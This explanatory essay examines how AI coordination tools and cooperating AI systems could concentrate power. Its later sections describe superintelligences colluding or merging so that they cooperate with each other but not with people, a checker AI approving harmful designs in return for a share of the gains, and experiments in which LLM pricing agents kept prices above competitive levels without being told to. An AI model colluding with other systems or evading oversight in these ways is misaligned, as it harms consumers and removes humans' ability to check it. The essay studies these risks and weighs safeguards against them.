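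Forethought expects some versions of these tools to do more good than harm, but it doesn't recommend speeding up all of them. It warns that large companies could use them to collude against the rest of society, and that a small group could use them to plot a coup. It notes that small cliques with clear shared interests already find it easier to act together, sometimes as cartels or oligarchies. Automated enforcement might also make people more selfish, because they could do business without a reputation for decency.

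Forethought worries most about confidential tools, because they could help with price-fixing, organised crime and coup plots. Outsiders can object to an agreement only if they know about it, and a plan to overthrow the government usually can't survive publicity. Openness therefore hinders many harmful agreements while leaving most harmless ones, such as a plan to repair a village well, unaffected. It also lets people check whether someone has manipulated the tool.

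Suppose an officer needs ten colleagues for a coup, and each colleague he approaches has a 10% chance of reporting him. He has a 35% chance of recruiting all ten without being reported. Now suppose all the officers can use a confidential matching tool. Each privately tells it whether he would join if ten others did, and the tool reveals the names of willing officers only if there are enough of them. An officer no longer has to expose himself before he knows he has support. The tool would greatly reduce the fear of exposure that governments have relied on for protection.

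Dissidents under a dictatorship could use the same tool to find out how many of their neighbours would join a protest. Forethought notes that tyrants have tried to restrict people's ability to network for this reason. Banning confidential tools would therefore remove a protection from people under repressive governments. Complete openness would also expose everyone's wishes to companies and states that might exploit them. Forethought suggests that a filter might control who can see which data, but says it doesn't know how best to resolve the conflict. Any filter would give power to whoever operates it.

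Wealth could affect who benefits even from transparent tools. Running AI systems costs money, and Forethought expects that tools for facilitation, negotiation and arbitration could favour wealthy actors by default. Large groups may also need far more computing than small ones. If every pair among 10,000 agents has to talk once, they need almost 50 million conversations, which would cost about $500,000 at a cent each. Five companies would need ten conversations, costing 10 cents. The larger group could cut its bill to $100 by sending everything through one central mediator, but it would then depend on that mediator.

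Some people may also get the tools earlier than others, which Forethought treats as largely part of the question of who adopts them and how quickly. One of its ideas is an AI tool that examines an organisation's rules for weaknesses, such as a voting procedure that a small group could exploit. Members can fix the weaknesses if everyone has the tool, but a plotter who gets it a year before anyone else can exploit them. Companies also have commercial reasons to adopt coordination tools quickly, while Forethought expects governments and whole societies to move more slowly. The few might therefore benefit first, even if the tools eventually did more for the many.

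Forethought still favours careful work on these tools, partly because it thinks someone will build them anyway, with less thought for the risks. It also thinks people may need the tools in order to agree on caution as AI becomes more powerful, and to organise against the abuses Forethought describes. These are reasons to influence which tools developers build and who gets them first, but they don't establish who would gain more power, which Forethought treats as an open question.

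### How a voting pact shifts power

An agreement can concentrate power even if nobody gains votes, money or weapons. Suppose three parties hold 40, 35 and 25 of the 100 seats in a council that decides by majority. No party can win alone, and any two can win together, so all three have equal voting power.

Then the parties with 35 and 25 seats commit to voting together. Together they control 60 seats, so the largest party can no longer influence any decision. If they also agree to choose their joint position by a majority of their combined seats, the party with 35 always outvotes its partner and decides everything.

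For example, the party with 35 seats may want a car park on a site where the other two want a playground. Parties with 65 of the 100 seats prefer the playground, but the pact obliges the party with 25 to support the car park, which wins by 60 votes to 40. In practice, one party now makes every decision, but the effective number of parties is still about 2.9 because it is calculated from the distribution of seats, which the pact did not change.

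The party with 25 seats gives up all its voting power, so it would presumably want something in return, such as a well-paid post for its leader. It could also insist that both partners approve their joint position. That rule would give each partner a veto over what they do together, though the party with 40 seats would still have no say.

Nesting, which helped Ostrom's communities grow, can have a similar effect. Suppose each of the 200 blocks of residents sends one delegate to a council, and each delegate votes as the majority of her block wants. A proposal needs the votes of 101 delegates, and 26 of a block's 50 residents are enough to decide how its delegate votes. As few as 2,626 people could therefore decide for all 10,000. A company that wanted to win over the coalition would know which residents to concentrate on.

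Voting pacts work only if the partners can check each other's votes. Council members usually vote in public, but the secret ballot prevents ordinary voters from proving how they voted, which makes their votes hard to buy. In *Land and Power* (2008), the economists Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson studied rural Chile, where landowners had long controlled how their workers voted. After a 1958 reform made the ballot effectively secret, right-wing parties, which the landowners favoured, lost support where such workers were most common.

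The reform weakened the landowners by making one kind of agreement unenforceable. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the claim about contracts, and it is good evidence because the change came from outside. An AI tool that let voters confidentially prove to a buyer how they voted could undo this protection.

### When nobody can trust an ally

People who take power by force can't ask a court to enforce their agreements with each other. In *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies* (2008), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled how this affects who ends up ruling. In their model, each person has a fixed amount of power. Any group with more than half the power in the current ruling coalition can expel the other members, who lose everything. Nobody can make a binding promise not to expel an ally later.

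Suppose Ada has a power of 3, Boris has 4 and Chen has 5. Ada and Boris together are strong enough to expel Chen, but Boris could then expel Ada, who is weaker than he is. Ada foresees this and refuses to help. The weaker member of any other pair would refuse for the same reason, so all three remain.

Distrust thus protects the person the other two would like to exclude. In general, a coalition lasts if every smaller group that could take over would itself fall apart. When members have roughly equal power, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin found that under majority rule only certain sizes are stable, including 1, 3, 7 and 15. A coalition of four is unstable because three members can expel the fourth and then stay together. A coalition of seven is stable because any breakaway group of four to six members would soon shrink to three, and the people who expect to be dropped won't join it.

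Their model also gives some support to Duettmann's hope that moderate powers will combine against a dominant one. Suppose Dana, with a power of 10, joins Ada, Boris and Chen, who have 12 between them. Dana could try to divide them by offering an alliance to one or two. But she is stronger than any two of them combined, and they wouldn't believe a promise not to turn on her allies next. All three therefore reject her offers and together expel her.

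Real rulers don't always see so far ahead. In 36 BC, Lepidus, one of three men who had divided the Roman world, lost his army when his soldiers deserted to Octavian, another of the three, who then removed him from power. That left Octavian and Mark Antony, and by 30 BC Octavian had defeated Antony and ruled alone. The split between Octavian and Antony fits the model, but under the model the three should have stayed together. The model assumes that everyone knows how powerful the others are, and that no one's power changes during the struggle.

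Other research suggests that distrust among rulers is an important limit on them. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, count palace coups and the breakdown of a ruler's coalition among the main internal threats to dictatorships. In *Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), the economist Roger Myerson cites a finding by the political scientist Milan Svolik that a leader's vulnerability to his inner circle may matter most for how long an autocracy lasts. In Myerson's own model, a leader might even want to be vulnerable, because supporters fear that he will not reward them once he has won. He can recruit more of them if he lets them meet as a court that could depose him for cheating any one of them.

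### When promises bind

Binding promises would change which coalitions can last. Suppose Ada, Boris and Chen can now make contracts they cannot break, and that whoever rules divides the spoils in proportion to power.

| Who rules | Ada (3) | Boris (4) | Chen (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| Ada and Boris | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Ada and Chen | 37.5% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Boris and Chen | 0% | 44% | 56% |

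Ada and Boris each do best by ruling together, so they promise never to expel each other and then expel Chen. The effective number of rulers, measured by their shares, falls from about 2.9 to just under 2. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin assume that nobody can make such promises, so this conclusion is an inference from their example and not a result in their paper.

Chen would probably try to save himself by offering Ada or Boris a better deal. If the partners can negotiate their shares, a rival offer could upset any division until two of them signed an exclusive contract, so each would hurry to sign one before the other two did. Faster agents would help whoever had them, and a confidential negotiation would keep the third person from making a counter-offer in time.

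In this case, the pair excludes the strongest person, but binding promises can also help the strongest person, as the example with Dana shows. She has 10 of the 22 units of power, so she needs only one ally to form a majority, and she can now promise that ally lasting safety. Under proportional shares, Ada would get 25% by joining Boris and Chen against Dana. Dana could offer her a guaranteed 40% and keep 60%. Boris and Chen could raise their offer to Ada, but Dana could then offer the same 40% to either of them instead.

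The Shapley value gives a rough measure of how much binding promises improve Dana's position. If the four people join a coalition in random order, Dana turns it into a majority whenever she arrives second or third, which is half the time. Her Shapley value is therefore 50%, and the other three split the rest equally, at about 17% each. Without binding promises, they expelled her and she got nothing. Contracts that every side can trust may help a dominant actor overcome the distrust that had united everyone else against her.

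Such a contract may be hard to write. Krier acknowledges that people with political power can't credibly promise not to abuse it later, because no outside body can enforce a contract against the sovereign. He hopes public records of agents' dealings will lead to worse consequences for those who break promises. A program could pay Ada a fixed sum every month, but it couldn't stop Dana's police from arresting her and taking the money.

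AI could provide a stronger guarantee if it controlled the police. Suppose two leaders merge their forces into an army of AI systems that accepts only orders both have approved. Neither can then use it against the other, so their alliance no longer depends on trust. Requiring two approvals is also a sensible protection against a coup by one person, but here it would let two people safely exclude everyone else. A leader who could bind himself to his supporters in a similar way would also have less need for the kind of court Myerson describes, which would have the power to remove him.

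Binding promises could protect a larger coalition too. Ada, Boris and Chen could all sign a contract that forbids any two of them from expelling the third. Chen would want to sign, because he is the likely victim. Ada and Boris would have less reason to, since they already expect to be the winning pair. If none of them knew which pair would win, each would weigh the chance of a larger share of the spoils against the risk of losing everything, and the contract would look more attractive. An agreement that includes everyone is therefore easier to reach early, before the parties, whether generals or AI developers, know who would be left out.

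## Cooperation between AI systems that leaves people out

The fifth premise is that many AI systems will check one another, so that none can dominate people. But systems that can restrain each other can also make deals. If they can reach and keep agreements that people can't take part in, they may act together on questions where people need them to disagree. Nobody can test this on the powerful systems the premise is about, but researchers have studied simple programs that read each other's code and AI agents that set prices.

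### Checks and balances among machines

The Foresight Institute chapter takes the US Constitution as a model. The founders gave each official only the power the job required and set institutions against each other. This made government slower, which the chapter presents as an acceptable tradeoff for avoiding tyranny. A similar arrangement among AI systems wouldn't require any of them to have ideal goals, as long as their goals differed and their means were limited.

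The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a tentative argument for having several superintelligent systems instead of one. Suppose each new system has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If a single system ends up in charge, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If there are many, about a tenth of them will share human values, and people can form coalitions with those systems, as small states do with larger ones. But people could die as bystanders if the systems fought each other.

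The argument depends on the systems being independent. If each system has a 10% chance of sharing human values, the chance that at least one of 20 independent systems does is 88%. If all 20 came from the same training process and inherited the same flaws, the chance would be close to 10%.

McCluskey objects that the US Constitution works partly because politicians have a limited ability to collude, whereas AI systems will probably have better tools for cooperation than people do. AI systems might keep each other in check while acting towards people as a single unchecked government that has little need for the people it governs. He compares people in that position to cats, which are good at getting people to feed them and pay their vet's bills but have no say when people cooperate to have them spayed. McCluskey expects reality to lie somewhere between the book's hope and this fear, and he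 can't tell which is closer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, is more certain. In *AGI ruin* (2022), he argues that 20 superintelligences would naturally "cooperate with each other but not with humanity". They could verify each other's promises by reasoning about each other's code, but people wouldn't understand the code well enough to join in. He also doubts that people could use one such system to check another's work, because the checker might approve a harmful design in return for a share of the gains.

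A commenter on *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* compares people who try to play AI systems off against each other to the leader of a developing country who tries this with two rival industrial nations. The rivals understand each other better than the leader understands either of them, so they see through the scheme. Weaker parties don't always lose this way. Siam gave up territory but stayed independent in the nineteenth century, partly because Britain and France each preferred a buffer state to a shared border. Siam benefited from their distrust of each other, and better tools for cooperation would reduce such distrust.

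### Merging instead of trading

In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) suggested a more extreme form of cooperation, in which AI systems merge. Dai pointed out that two companies that want to work together can either trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they may miss good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the larger company has to keep its managers and staff from pursuing their own interests. Coase used a similar comparison to explain the size of firms. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive for AI systems, because two of them could create a third that pursued both their goals.

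Suppose two AI systems could fight over 100 units of resources. The war would destroy 20 units, and the stronger system would have a 60% chance of winning the rest. On average, the stronger system would end up with 48 units and the weaker one with 32. If they instead build a successor that spends 60 units on the stronger system's goal and 40 on the weaker one's, both do better. They don't need the consent of people who live on those resources unless those people could also fight back.

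The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that people could live among far more capable AI systems much as retirees live in a foreign country. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need the inhabitants to respect their property. AI systems would have a reason to uphold the laws that protected people if they used the same laws to keep the peace among themselves. Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) argues that systems able to merge wouldn't need laws for this, so people couldn't rely on shared laws for protection.

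Dai also saw a problem for developers who try to build safe systems. A system that lets people shut it down or change it could hardly merge with one that doesn't, so if merging made systems much more powerful, the safer systems would fall behind.

It is very unclear whether AI systems could merge at all. Paulson (2023), in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, notes that Dai's proposal involves combining utility functions, which are formulas that score outcomes by how much a system wants them. AI systems may not have explicit formulas like these. Reading each other's code may not help either. Paulson compares it to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans.

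The AI forecaster Matthew Barnett accepts that AI systems may eventually coordinate much better than people, but he expects this ability to grow gradually and to vary between systems. He thinks law, compromise and trade emerge fairly reliably among agents with different goals and unequal power, because even powerful agents usually do better by working within the law than by fighting. He also expects people to hand over control while AI systems are only modestly better at coordinating than people. If the systems started to act as one, he thinks people would see power concentrating and could pull back before the harm became extreme.

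A gradual change would be easier to stop than a sudden one, but people would still have to agree to stop it, perhaps after their companies and governments had come to depend on the AI systems. Rules that powerful parties make among themselves also don't have to protect weaker ones. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part. Barnett's argument therefore gives more reason to expect AI systems to keep peace with each other than to expect them to treat people well.

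### Programs that read each other's code

Open-source game theory studies what happens when players can read each other's programs before they act. Its standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3 each | Ann 0, Ben 5 |
| Ann defects | Ann 5, Ben 0 | 1 each |

If Ben cooperates, Ann gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. She is better off defecting either way, and so is he. Two selfish people who play once and can't make binding promises will therefore get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated.

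Now suppose Ann and Ben each submit a program that reads the other's code and then plays for them. They can then make a promise that people usually can't: "cooperate if and only if I can verify that you will cooperate" (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026).

*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a simple program of this kind, CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If Ann and Ben both submit CliqueBot, they get 3 each. If Ann switches to a program that always defects, Ben's CliqueBot defects too because the code differs, and Ann gets only 1. Neither player can gain by changing only their own program, which is how *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program equilibrium.

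CliqueBot would not cooperate with a copy of itself that contained one extra space. A program called FairBot avoids this problem by cooperating if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. According to the theorem, if we can prove that a claim would be true if it were provable, then we can prove the claim itself.

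If the claim that both FairBots cooperate were provable, each FairBot would find a proof and cooperate, which would make the claim true. By Löb's theorem, the claim is therefore provable, so two FairBots with enough time to search will find a proof and cooperate. Nobody can exploit FairBot by defecting against it, because there is no valid proof that a defector will cooperate.

These programs show how AI systems might come to deal with each other rather than with people. Suppose an AI system can make a one-time deal either with another readable program or with a person whose intentions it can't verify. It does better to choose the program, because it can expect a payoff of 3 from the program and only 1 from the person. The person could solve this problem by sending a readable program of her own, as Alice and Bob do in the Foresight Institute's example. But if she can't follow the program's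 reasoning, she has to trust whoever built it.

The Foresight Institute chapter recognises this danger, warning that AI agents might out-cooperate people because they are better at making binding commitments.

However, transparency doesn't make cooperation simple. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, found that institutions that can fully see each other's procedures can cooperate when one would expect them to defect. They consider even single games of this kind poorly understood and list ten open problems. Today's language models are also much harder to read than FairBot, since nobody can prove how a model with billions of internal numbers will behave. A model could write a short, readable program to act for it, but this would help only if the other side could be sure that the program controls what happens.

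### How patient a cartel has to be

AI agents that deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate without reading each other's code. Companies that keep prices high together face the same temptation as players in the prisoner's dilemma. Each could earn more for a while by undercutting the others, but the fear of a price war can stop it from doing so.

Suppose n equal firms sell the same product, and together they can earn a monopoly profit of π in each period. If they all keep the price high, each earns π/n. A firm that cuts its price slightly takes all the customers and earns almost π, but from then on its rivals sell at cost and nobody makes a profit. As in the selectorate model, δ measures patience: it is today's value of a dollar that arrives one period later. Keeping the price high is worth (π/n)/(1 − δ) in total, and cheating doesn't pay if:

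(π/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ π

This simplifies to:

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two firms need a patience of at least 0.5 to collude, and ten firms need at least 0.9. Collusion is harder in larger groups because each firm gets a smaller share of the profit and so has more to gain by taking the whole market.

Firms that can respond faster can sustain a high price while caring less about the distant future. Suppose a dollar next year is worth only 50 cents to each firm today, perhaps because the firm may go bankrupt first. If the firms set prices once a year, δ is 0.5 and at most two of them can sustain the high price. If they set prices every week, the weekly δ is about 0.987 and up to 75 firms can sustain it. The firms are equally patient in both cases, but with weekly pricing a cheater has only a week to profit before the price war starts.

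AI agents can watch prices and respond within seconds, so they could meet this condition even in markets with many sellers. But the condition describes when a cartel could last, and separate agents would still have to reach a high price without an agreement. They would also need to see one another's prices, since rivals can't punish a price cut they don't notice.

### What pricing agents have done

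The best-known early experiment is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues, who let simple learning programs compete in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a method that tries out actions and keeps updating an estimate of each one's payoff. Nobody told them to collude, but they learned to charge more than competitive prices and to punish rivals that undercut them. The punishment faded over several periods, after which prices recovered.

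These programs needed long, costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them. Language models don't need that training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in charge of prices in a similar market, in 42 runs of 300 periods each. They told the agents to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or punishment or revealing that the competitor was a machine. Each agent saw its competitor's prices and its own sales and profits.

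Fish and colleagues tried two sets of instructions, and prices settled above the competitive level with both. When the instructions repeated the importance of profit, total profits came close to what a monopolist would earn. Prices were lower when the instructions instead mentioned that lower prices usually bring more sales. A regulator reading either set would have found nothing that obviously told the agents to overcharge customers.

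Fish and colleagues also reset the simulation and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set higher prices, so concern about price wars was at least part of the reason for the high prices. Their main results also held for GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

But high prices don't prove that anyone would punish a cheater. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for punishment by making two copies of a running market and forcing one agent to cut its price in only one of them. For example, if both agents were charging 1.81 and one dropped to 1.63, a rival that matched the cut would charge 1.63 in the next period of that copy and 1.81 in the other. Q-learning programs in Calvano's market cut their prices by 1.3 times as much as the cheater had. Only one of the nine language models that Tran and Yu tested without special training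 punished price cuts.

Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one. This is compatible with what Fish and colleagues found, since an agent may keep its price high to avoid a price war that its rival would never start. Customers pay too much whether or not the rival would retaliate, but high prices are less stable if it wouldn't, because a seller that tries undercutting will find it profitable.

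The way agents are trained can also change how they collude. Tran and Yu trained a small language model against a rival that copied its last price, and it learned to keep prices high but not to punish price cuts. When they trained it against a rival that cheated by cutting prices, it learned to match the cuts. When each agent then played against a copy of itself, both pairs earned almost full cartel profits. Only the agents trained against a cheater could defend those profits, and only in four of nine training runs. An authority that looked only at profits couldn't have told the two pairs apart. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) also warns that high profits alone don't establish collusion.

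Collusion often weakens when the agents differ or there are more of them. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1. They told some agents to maximise profits over a long period and made others short-sighted.

| Competing agents | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
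| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These results give some support to the hope that diverse systems will check each other. Collusion weakened when systems differed in patience, information or type of algorithm, but not when they differed in model size, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. If this pattern held elsewhere, a mix of stronger and weaker systems with similar goals would offer little protection against collusion. The evidence on diversity is also somewhat mixed, since Fish and colleagues found that their results held when firms used different kinds of pricing agent.

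Keppo and colleagues also found that agents based on GPT-5-mini responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. Such instructions are easy to add, but a firm that profits from high prices has no reason to include them unless the law requires it. Competition law mainly targets agreements between people, and these agents made no agreement. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that the law tolerates unspoken collusion among people because they find it hard to sustain, which may not be true of AI agents. It proposes certifying agents before they make market decisions.

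Simulated markets are much simpler than real ones, where costs change and new competitors appear. But some evidence comes from real markets too. Hadfield and Koh point to research on German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. Keppo and colleagues report that this research found profit margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted the algorithms.

Price collusion falls far short of AI systems governing people together. The agents in these experiments were following instructions to earn money for a firm, and any extra profit would go to the firm's owners. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) also found that language models tended to cooperate in two other games, but the results depended on the instructions and the model. Still, the experiments show that separate AI agents can act together at other people's expense without anyone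 asking them to.

### How to make collusion harder

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could readily avoid collusion among very capable AI systems by using them in the right way. He suggested having several different systems offer competing answers and others criticise them. A single honest critic could then expose a misleading answer. He also suggested giving each system only the information its task requires and keeping it from remembering earlier tasks.

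If a bad proposal has a 50% chance of getting past any one critic, it has about a 3% chance of getting past five independent critics. If the five are copies of the same model and all make the same mistakes, the chance remains 50%. Developers therefore have to pay for systems that are really different, perhaps from rival companies, and for running several of them on every task.

Limiting memory removes the threat that holds a cartel together, because a system that can't remember who cheated last time can't punish the cheater. But FairBot needs no memory, because it cooperates based on what it reads in the other program's code. Limits on memory therefore have to be combined with limits on what the systems can learn about each other.

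These limits also make the systems less useful. An assistant that forgets everything can't manage a project that lasts for months, and one that sees only part of a problem may give worse advice. McCluskey doesn't think these drawbacks are too great, but he doubts that a typical software developer would accept them without widespread concern about collusion. He gives Drexler's ideas a 50% chance of providing enough time to find a more stable solution. Meanwhile, developers have been moving away from limits on memory, which Fish and colleagues note has become a standard part of agents built on language models.

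## Who enforces the contracts

Programs that can read each other's code may be able to keep a deal without outside help, but most contracts need someone to enforce them. The sixth premise is that people can have their contracts enforced without the enforcer dominating them. An enforcer has to be stronger than anyone it might need to punish. A court can make the richest company in a country pay its debts only if the police behind the court are stronger than the company's guards. A government that controls those police could also use them to seize the company.

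An enforcer records what the parties agreed to do, finds out whether they did it, and compels them if they didn't. Computer networks can now spread the record-keeping across thousands of machines, but dividing the use of force has proved harder.

### Why a ruler's promises are hard to believe

Acemoglu (2003), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, argues that the Coase theorem fails in politics because people who hold political power cannot bind their own future actions. If the theorem held, a ruler with a wasteful policy could always sell a better one to the people who would gain from it. Societies would then argue only over how to divide the gains, and who ruled would matter much less.

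Suppose a farmer's field yields 100 sacks of grain a year if he spends the equivalent of 40 sacks on irrigation, and 20 sacks if he doesn't. The ruler normally takes half of the smaller harvest, which leaves each with 10. The ruler promises to take only 30 sacks if the farmer irrigates. The farmer would have 30 sacks after his costs, so both would be better off.

A ruler may promise to take only part of a farmer's harvest, but once the grain is in the barn, the ruler can take all of it. The farmer could sue a neighbour who broke such a promise, but no court can force the ruler to keep it. Because the farmer expects to lose the harvest, he doesn't irrigate, and both he and the ruler stay poor.

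The farmer could instead offer the ruler 35 sacks a year to disband his army and retire. The ruler would gain from that too, but without an army he couldn't make the farmer keep paying. Whoever holds power after the deal can break it, so a ruler may block a change that would make everyone richer if it would also remove him from power. Rulers also choose bad policies by mistake, so a wasteful policy isn't proof of a commitment problem.

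A ruler may still keep his word if he expects to need the farmer again. Suppose that after one betrayal the farmer never irrigates again. The ruler then gets 100 sacks this year and 10 in every later year, compared with 30 every year if he is honest. With δ measuring his patience as before, honesty pays if:

30/(1 − δ) ≥ 100 + 10δ/(1 − δ)

This requires a δ of at least 0.78, so a ruler with a δ of 0.9 keeps his promise. Medieval merchants sometimes bound rulers by a similar threat to trade elsewhere. But the danger of being overthrown can make a ruler less trustworthy. If the ruler with a δ of 0.9 also has a one in four chance of losing power each year, his effective δ falls to about 0.68, and he does better by seizing the harvest.

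New technology could also weaken the promise. If the ruler had machines that could get him 25 sacks a year from the field after a betrayal, he would need a δ of at least 0.93 to keep his word. The ruler with a δ of 0.9 would then break his, because he would lose too little from the farmer's refusal.

Promises are also hard to believe when power is shifting quickly. Suppose two factions, North and South, can share a country's revenue of 100 a year for two years. A war would destroy a fifth of the revenue in each remaining year and give the winner the rest. North has a 90% chance of winning a war this year but only a 10% chance next year. If North attacks now, it can expect 144 in total. If it waits, South can give it at most this year's 100. Next year South could expect 72 from a war, so whatever it promises now, it won't leave North more than 28, and North's total would be at most 128, less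 than it expects from attacking.

North therefore attacks, even though South would gladly give it 150 in exchange for peace. South cannot make that offer believable because nobody could force it to pay next year. A sudden lead in military AI could put rival governments in the same position.

### Can a well-audited state be the guarantor?

Krier proposes several ways to restrain a state that has no enforcer above it. One is the public record of AI agents' dealings, which would make theft by officials harder to hide. He would also use AI to audit public spending and look for corruption and companies capturing their regulators. The state would do less planning and act as a "framework guarantor", defining people's rights, enforcing their contracts and protecting them from violence.

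In his example of how openness can help, a billionaire who wants to close a public beach for a party has to make a public offer to everyone who would lose access. He might still try to bribe an official, but people could compare the official's decision with the public offers, and automated audits would make the bribe riskier.

This works on the billionaire because the state has power over him and can stop the party. Audits of the state itself work only if people can act on the findings. In the farming example, the ruler might claim that he took the whole harvest to pay for a war. Public accounts could show all the farmers at once that there was no war, which would make it easier for them to refuse together. Auditing helps people who have leverage but lack information, but it does little for farmers whose refusal the ruler can ignore.

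The auditor also needs protection. A government that can edit the records, choose the auditing software or switch it off doesn't have to fear the results. Several auditors working separately for the courts, the opposition and the press would be harder to evade, if the government couldn't refuse them the data.

Another part of Krier's plan could make a bad government more powerful. He wants the law to set the outer limit on what any agent will do, with the provider's terms and the user's wishes applying inside that limit. This is sensible protection against fraud and bioweapons. But suppose a new government bans unlicensed protests. People have often broken such laws and accepted the consequences. If everyone's agents strictly obeyed the law, they would all stop helping to organise such protests on the day the ban took effect. Krier also expects the state to be gradually automated, which would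 leave fewer officials who could refuse to enforce the ban.

Krier's proposals would probably improve a state that elections and independent courts already restrain, but they offer much less to people whose government has escaped those restraints. Krier calls the problem tricky.

### Contracts that carry themselves out

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Nick Szabo popularised a different approach, the smart contract, which is a program that carries out an agreement's terms by itself. He compared it to a vending machine, which releases a drink when someone inserts a coin, without either side having to trust the other or call a lawyer.

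Most smart contracts today run on a blockchain, a record of who owns what, which many computers store and update together. The computers add transactions in batches called blocks and reject any block that breaks their common rules. A program on a blockchain could act as the escrow for the shekels Bob wants to pay Alice for a gourd.

The program controls only what is on the blockchain. It can release the shekels, but it can't detect whether a gourd has arrived, so Bob and Alice need a sensor, a courier or an arbitrator to report the delivery. Whoever controls that report decides whether the shekels are released. The program also can't make Alice grow another gourd if the first one rots.

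A smart contract usually needs a deposit to enforce a promise about the future. If a builder promises to repair a roof or pay $5,000, the contract can guarantee the payment only if the builder first locks up $5,000. A large firm can do this easily, but a roofer with $300 in savings can't, even if he is honest. A court can let him work without a deposit and collect from his later earnings if he breaks his promise. Smart contracts may therefore be most useful to people who already have wealth to pledge.

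Smart contracts can also contain mistakes. The DAO was an investment fund run by smart contracts on Ethereum, a large blockchain whose currency is ether. In June 2016, someone exploited a flaw in the fund's code and withdrew about 3.6 million ether, worth tens of millions of dollars. The code allowed the withdrawal, but in July most of the people who ran Ethereum's computers adopted a new version of the blockchain's record that returned the money.

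The decision rescued the investors, but it also showed that people could override the program if enough of them agreed. Those who objected kept running the old version, which survives as Ethereum Classic. This kind of enforcement lets people who dislike a decision leave with a copy of the system, an advantage that citizens who dislike a court's ruling usually don't have. The value of leaving depends on how many others leave too, because a currency is of little use if hardly anyone accepts it.

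### Who adds the blocks

Some participants can end up doing most of the work of running a blockchain, even if its rules put no one in charge. On Bitcoin, the oldest large blockchain, computers called miners compete to add each block and earn a reward. A miner's chance of winning is proportional to its computing power.

The network adds a block about every ten minutes, or roughly 52,560 a year. A miner with one hundred-thousandth of the computing power earns a reward about once every two years on average, and has a 59% chance of earning nothing in a given year. Most miners therefore join a pool, which combines their computing power and pays each a steady share of the rewards. The pool's operator usually chooses which transactions go into its blocks.

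Adem Efe Gencer and colleagues reported in *Decentralization in Bitcoin and Ethereum Networks* (2018) that the top four Bitcoin miners, counting each pool as one miner, had over 53% of the mining power on average. By early 2025, six pools were adding more than 95% of the blocks, according to the developer 0xB10C in *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025*. Some apparently separate pools also seemed to use block designs from one large pool, AntPool, so counting pools by name may overstate the number of independent operators.

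Mining pools depend on miners, who can leave. In June 2014, a pool called GHash.io briefly reached about half of Bitcoin's mining power, enough to threaten the network's security. Some miners moved elsewhere, and the operator promised to keep its share below 40%. Lin William Cong, Zhiguo He and Jiasun Li argue in *Decentralized Mining in Centralized Pools* (2021) that large pools also tend to limit their own growth by charging higher fees. So a pool's share of mining power overstates its lasting control, as long as its miners notice what it is doing and care enough to switch.

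In 2022, Ethereum replaced miners with validators, who pledge ether as a deposit for the right to add blocks. Most validators leave assembling the blocks to specialised companies called builders. Builders bid in an auction, and the winner pays the validator to add its block. The order of transactions in a block is valuable because, for example, someone who sees a large purchase coming can buy first and sell at the higher price it causes.

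In *Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?* (2024), Burak Öz and colleagues found that three builders built 80% of the auctioned blocks between October 2023 and March 2024. Sen Yang, Kartik Nayak and Fan Zhang reported a combined share of more than 85% for two builders later that year, in *Decentralization of Ethereum's Builder Market*. The shares of those two builders alone put the effective number of builders below three.

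Private access to transactions helps explain this. Traders want a place in the next block, so they send their most valuable orders to the builders most likely to win it. Those orders let these builders bid more, which makes them more likely to win again. A newcomer has to pay for orders or accept losses until it has won enough auctions to attract traders.

Ethereum's developers encouraged the separation of builders from validators partly so that small validators wouldn't need expensive trading skills. The separation may well have helped validators stay numerous, but very few builders ended up doing the skilled work.

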